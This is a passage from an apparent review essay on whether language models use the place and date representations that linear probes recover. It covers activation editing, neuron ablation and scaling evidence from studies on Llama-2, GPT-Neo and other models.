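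Whether a linear probe can find the map also depends on the type of network. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained small transformers and recurrent networks (which read a sequence one step at a time) on walks over a grid. Both predicted the next step as well as possible. In the transformers, a linear formula could recover the walker's position right after the first attention step. The recurrent networks must also have tracked the position, but they had no separate stage where it was as easy to read.

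Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained models on different sets of tasks involving the same 5,075 real cities. The cities had code names such as "c_1234", so their spelling gave no clue to their location. Each model learned up to seven tasks, such as giving the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three, and never saw coordinates. Models trained on a single task arranged the cities in very different ways, although a linear probe could recover coordinates from most of them. Models trained on two or three tasks had more similar arrangements, even when they had no task in common. With all seven tasks, the strongest directions in the activations showed a recognisable world map without any probe. Larger language models can do more kinds of task, so size might improve organisation in this way, but Park did not vary model size.

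Park then trained the seven-task model further on 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, called Atlantis. When the new examples involved angles and compass directions, the cities fit sensibly into the existing map. When they included distances, the model learned to answer distance questions about Atlantis, but a probe trained on the old cities misplaced the new ones by nearly ten times as much. A model trained on Atlantis from the start placed its cities as well as any others. So a model can store correct facts about a place without adding it to the map that a probe reads. This could also happen to some of the obscure towns that only a large model knows.

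## Whether models use what the probe reads

Park's model gave correct distances for Atlantis cities that the probe had put in the wrong place. Conversely, a probe may recover a town's position correctly from the activations even though the model's later layers don't use it. Researchers test for this by editing the activations and checking whether the model's answer changes.

### Editing an activation

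Suppose an activation has two numbers and both rise with latitude. The probe relies on the second because it is less noisy, while the later layers use only the first. The probe's predictions are accurate, but adding 10 to the second number has no effect on what the model writes. More generally, if the score of an answer depends on the activation a through a dot product r·a, then adding α times the probe's weights w to a changes that score by α(r·w), which is zero if r and w are perpendicular.

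An edit along a probe's weights can have no effect even if the model uses the information, because those weights can be a poor direction for editing. Suppose an activation has two numbers, where the first is latitude plus a random error and the second is the same error alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). But a rise in latitude moves the activation along (1, 0), so an edit to latitude should follow that direction.

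*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that, for truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for detecting the concept differed from the best direction for changing the model's output in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The best directions for changing the output were closer to the difference between the two groups' average activations. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), restricting probes to directions that can affect later layers improved the median effect of edits by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and reduced detection accuracy by only 3%.

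A large enough edit in any direction can disturb a model. To count as evidence that the model uses what the probe reads, an edit along the probe's direction should therefore have a larger effect than an equally large edit in a random direction.

### Single neurons for places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark looked in Llama-2 7B's neurons for evidence that the model uses what the probe reads. Neurons are the numbers in the longer vector that each layer computes in its second step, 11,008 per layer in this model. Each neuron responds to one direction in the activation and adds another direction back. Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as the probe's, and found some that track location or date across every type of entity in a dataset.

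These neurons partly answer the worry that the geometry comes from the probe, because the probe learned from coordinates but a neuron's weights come only from training to predict text. However, Gurnee and Tegmark used the probe to pick these few neurons out of about 350,000, and a neuron that merely responds to recent pop music would also correlate with release dates.

One neuron in layer 19 had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Gurnee and Tegmark gave the model prompts that named a famous song, film or book and ended with "was written in 19", so the next digit gives the decade. They fixed the neuron at each of a range of values on every token, with nine other neurons from the same layer for comparison. Changing this neuron alone changed the predicted decade for all three works, though three famous works are a small sample.

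They also set two place neurons and two date neurons to zero, one at a time, while the model processed Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they listed the ten passages where the model's prediction of the next token worsened most. Without one of the place neurons, the probability of "Europe" after "Mount Etna, one of the tallest active volcanoes in" fell by a factor of about seven. In five of that neuron's ten passages the next word was "Europe", and in two others it was "Western" or "Southern". The neuron looks more like a label for a continent than a coordinate. All ten passages for the other place neuron were about climate.

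The date neuron with the 0.77 correlation mattered most for predicting titles, such as the name of a band's third album. Only two of its ten passages ended in the digit of a year. Knowing the period may help the model guess a title, but the neuron does not seem to be dedicated to dates. These lists show only the worst cases, so they don't show how much the model relies on the neurons on average.

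### Moving a city

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited whole activations instead of single neurons. They trained probes on activations from GPT-Neo (1.3B parameters) and DeBERTa-v2 (1.5B) to predict the coordinates of cities in 100 countries. They then changed a city's activation in small steps so that the probe's prediction moved towards the true location or away from it.

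The main test used GPT-Neo and prompts of the form "Paris is located in the country of". Chen and colleagues edited the city's last token at layer 12, in 80 steps. Edits away from the true location lowered the share of correct answers by about 50 percentage points, to nearly zero. Edits towards it raised the share by only 0.18 points, which Chen and colleagues suggest is because the model was already close to its best possible performance.

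The imbalance may have a simpler cause. With a linear probe and squared error, each step towards the target multiplies the probe's error by a factor such as 0.95, and each step away multiplies it by 1.05. After 80 steps, the error has almost vanished if the steps were towards the target, and has grown about 50-fold if they were away from it. Edits towards the truth can move the activation only far enough to correct the probe's error, while edits away can push it far outside its normal range, where the model might fail at any task. Chen and colleagues also used other kinds of probe, for which the numbers would differ, and they report no comparison with random edits of the same size for this test.

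A more informative experiment moved Tokyo to the coordinates of Buenos Aires. Chen and colleagues took the answer from a separate classifier, which they had trained to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. This task doesn't require any knowledge of where the country is. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, though the change was too small to alter the answer. A map would produce this pattern, but the pattern also fits a model with labels for countries and continents. Barenholtz found that probes mostly sort places by country, so pushing an activation along a probe's direction probably strengthens some country labels and weakens others.

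### Changing a date

Interventions on dates have worked better. Heinzerling and Inui took the directions that best predicted a model's own answers about a property, such as birth year, and added various amounts of each to the model's activations for 100 new people or places. They edited the activations at the end of the name and the tokens around it, in five neighbouring layers about 30% of the way through the model.

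Llama-2 13B normally gives Karl Popper's birth year correctly as 1902. As Heinzerling and Inui shifted its activations further along one direction, the answer became 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and finally 2012. Shifting them the opposite way gave 1882 and then 1880. Across all 100 people, the correlation between the strength of the edit and the stated birth year was 0.84. The correlation was 0.88 for elevation, but only 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. The answers often jumped, as when the stated population of Zittau, a German town, went from 40,000 to 7.5 billion, the population of the Earth.

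Modell edited activations in Llama-2 7B using the curve that the manifold method had found for release dates. For 1,400 songs, films and books, Modell added the point on the curve for a target year to the activation at the end of the title, and recorded the probability that the model would state a year within two years of the target. The edits had some success, but how much depended heavily on the target year. In most cases the model still answered with a year. Modell did not edit the activations of places.

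These edits worked best at layer 8 or layer 14 of 32, depending on the work's decade. Their effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone from layer 20 onwards. But a probe reads release dates about as well from the late layers as from the middle ones. By the late layers, the model has probably copied the date to later tokens, so the copy at the end of the title no longer affects the answer. Gurnee and Tegmark's main probe scores for Llama-2 7B come from about layer 19, where a probe still reads the date well but editing it has almost no effect.

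Other recent work on time has had mixed results. In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) pushed four models of 8B to 14B parameters towards earlier periods of English and Chinese, and the models' English output took on words such as "thou" and "hath". This changes the style and outlook of the text, not the date of any particular event. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) found features that respond to single years from 2020 to 2024, but amplifying them often failed to change the year the model's answer referred to. One suggested reason is that the original time phrase stayed in the prompt and conflicted with the edit.

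### Questions that need a comparison

A model could state a date from memory without using a timeline. A question such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?" is a harder test, because the answer depends on the order of two dates. *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* describes edits to the internal representation of the second name in such questions, in instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers counted how often the edits flipped the answer between yes and no, and compared this with edits in random directions.

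For birth and death years in Llama 3 8B, edits along the probe's direction flipped clearly more answers than random edits did. Birth years gave similar results in the other two models. For latitude ("Is Cairo's latitude higher than Jerusalem's?"), tested only in Llama 3 8B, the edits had little more effect than random ones. Yet a linear formula with five directions predicted latitude with an R² above 0.8. So a probe could read latitude, but the model seems to have hardly used it for this question.

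The model answered only about 56% of the latitude comparisons correctly with the best prompt, compared with 75% for dates. Since guessing gives 50%, there may have been little reasoning for an edit to disturb. The positive result for dates has a weakness too, because the researchers counted any change of answer without checking whether making the second person older changed it in the right direction.

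### What models encode and what they state

Editing shows whether information affects an answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) studied the related question of how much information a model holds without ever stating it. They used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, had another language model mark them, and added the correct answer if it was missing.

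One study measured knowledge as the share of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct answer scored higher. It compared scores from a linear probe on the activations with scores from the model's output, such as the probability of an answer or the probability of "True" when the model has to judge it. One question asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose model number is also the name of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B's answer probabilities ranked 3 of 8 pairs correctly, its true-or-false judgements ranked 5, and the probe ranked all 8.

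On average, the probe's score was 40% higher than the best score from the output. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Some of the gap may exist because the probe was trained on questions with known answers and the output scores were not.

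Recall tests therefore miss some of what models store, and how much they miss differs between model families. If larger models also output a larger share of the facts they store, some of their gains on recall tests come from better expression and not from more stored facts. Gekhman and colleagues can't test this because they used only models of 7B to 9B, due to the cost, and none of the studies here measures the gap between stored and stated facts at several sizes. In Llama-2, recall errors and errors on most place and date probes fell by similar proportions from 7B to 70B. This gives no sign that the gap changed much, though the two measures covered different facts.

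### Marcus's objection

Marcus objected that correlations with space, which much older statistical methods also find, are not a model of space. In his view, something counts as a model only if a system can use it for other purposes, such as navigation or answering new questions. He also passed on Davis's complaint that the probe's longitude scale does not wrap around at 180 degrees.

The point about longitude concerns the probe. Chen and colleagues instead trained probes on distance over the Earth's surface, which separated countries more clearly on the map for GPT-Neo.

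For dates, the interventions answer part of the objection. Pushing along the directions that a probe finds changes the stated birth year from 1902 to 1929, 1957 and so on, which would not happen if those directions were only a by-product of word statistics. The model uses something along those directions when it states a date, and probably also when it compares two. But this falls far short of showing that the model has a general timeline it can apply to any question.

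For places, the objection largely stands. The successful edits changed answers about countries, which need no map. The question about latitude, which does need one, gave a weak result. Models' behaviour suggests a similar limit. *GPSBench* (2026) found that models know geography robustly at a coarse scale but are poor at matching coordinates to particular cities. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), edits changed, in 74.3% of cases, a model's answer about where an object was, but the prompt described the scene, so the model did not have to recall any geography.

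None of these studies ran Davis's test of whether the distances a model states match the positions where the probe misplaces cities. Park's result for Atlantis comes closest, and there the distances followed the true positions, not the probe's. Davis would have expected this mismatch, but it doesn't show that the model lacks a map. Ridge regression pulls a probe's uncertain predictions towards the average position of its training places, which can be enough to put an American town in the Atlantic. A fairer test would be to edit the activation of an American city along the longitude direction and check whether the model's stated distance to London shrinks.

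### Whether size changes how much models use

The table lists the models in each study that edited activations for places, dates or periods.

| Study | Models edited | Sizes per family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gurnee and Tegmark | Llama-2 7B | One |
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-Neo 1.3B, DeBERTa-v2 1.5B | One |
| Heinzerling and Inui | Llama-2 7B and 13B, Falcon 7B, Mistral 7B | Two for Llama-2 |
| *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B | One |
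| Modell | Llama-2 7B | One |
| An and colleagues | Qwen2.5 14B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B | One |

Only Heinzerling and Inui edited activations in models of two sizes from the same family. They measured how closely the value the model gave followed the strength of the edit, both for the property they targeted and for unrelated ones. For example, an edit to birth year should not change the model's answer about a town's population.

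| Average correlation with the strength of the edit | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 13B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targeted property | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Other properties | 0.53 | 0.58 |

In the 7B model, edits affected other properties almost as much as the intended one, but in the 13B model they were more specific. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model uses shared directions for "small" and "large" numbers of any kind, while the larger one also has separate directions for each property. That would make the larger model better organised in a way that probe scores don't show, since the two models' R² values were nearly the same. Heinzerling and Inui chose the layers and tokens using the 7B model, so that choice doesn't explain the 13B model's advantage.

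The evidence is still thin. Some side effects are reasonable, because someone born later usually dies later. The average of 0.85 is also hard to reconcile with the correlations of 0.55 for longitude and 0.65 for population in the same model. Heinzerling and Inui report no edits in random directions, a control that matters more when comparing models of different sizes. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found, in experiments on yes-or-no answers, that larger models were especially resistant to edits in arbitrary directions, while edits along the probe's direction worked about equally well in all the models.

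Wu and Wei's fits also showed that estimates of the effect of size are unreliable over a step as short as 7B to 13B. None of the studies in the table included edits to places or dates in a 70B model, although much of the rise in probe scores comes between 13B and 70B. Any claim that scaling makes models use an internal map or timeline more therefore rests on one comparison between two fairly small models.
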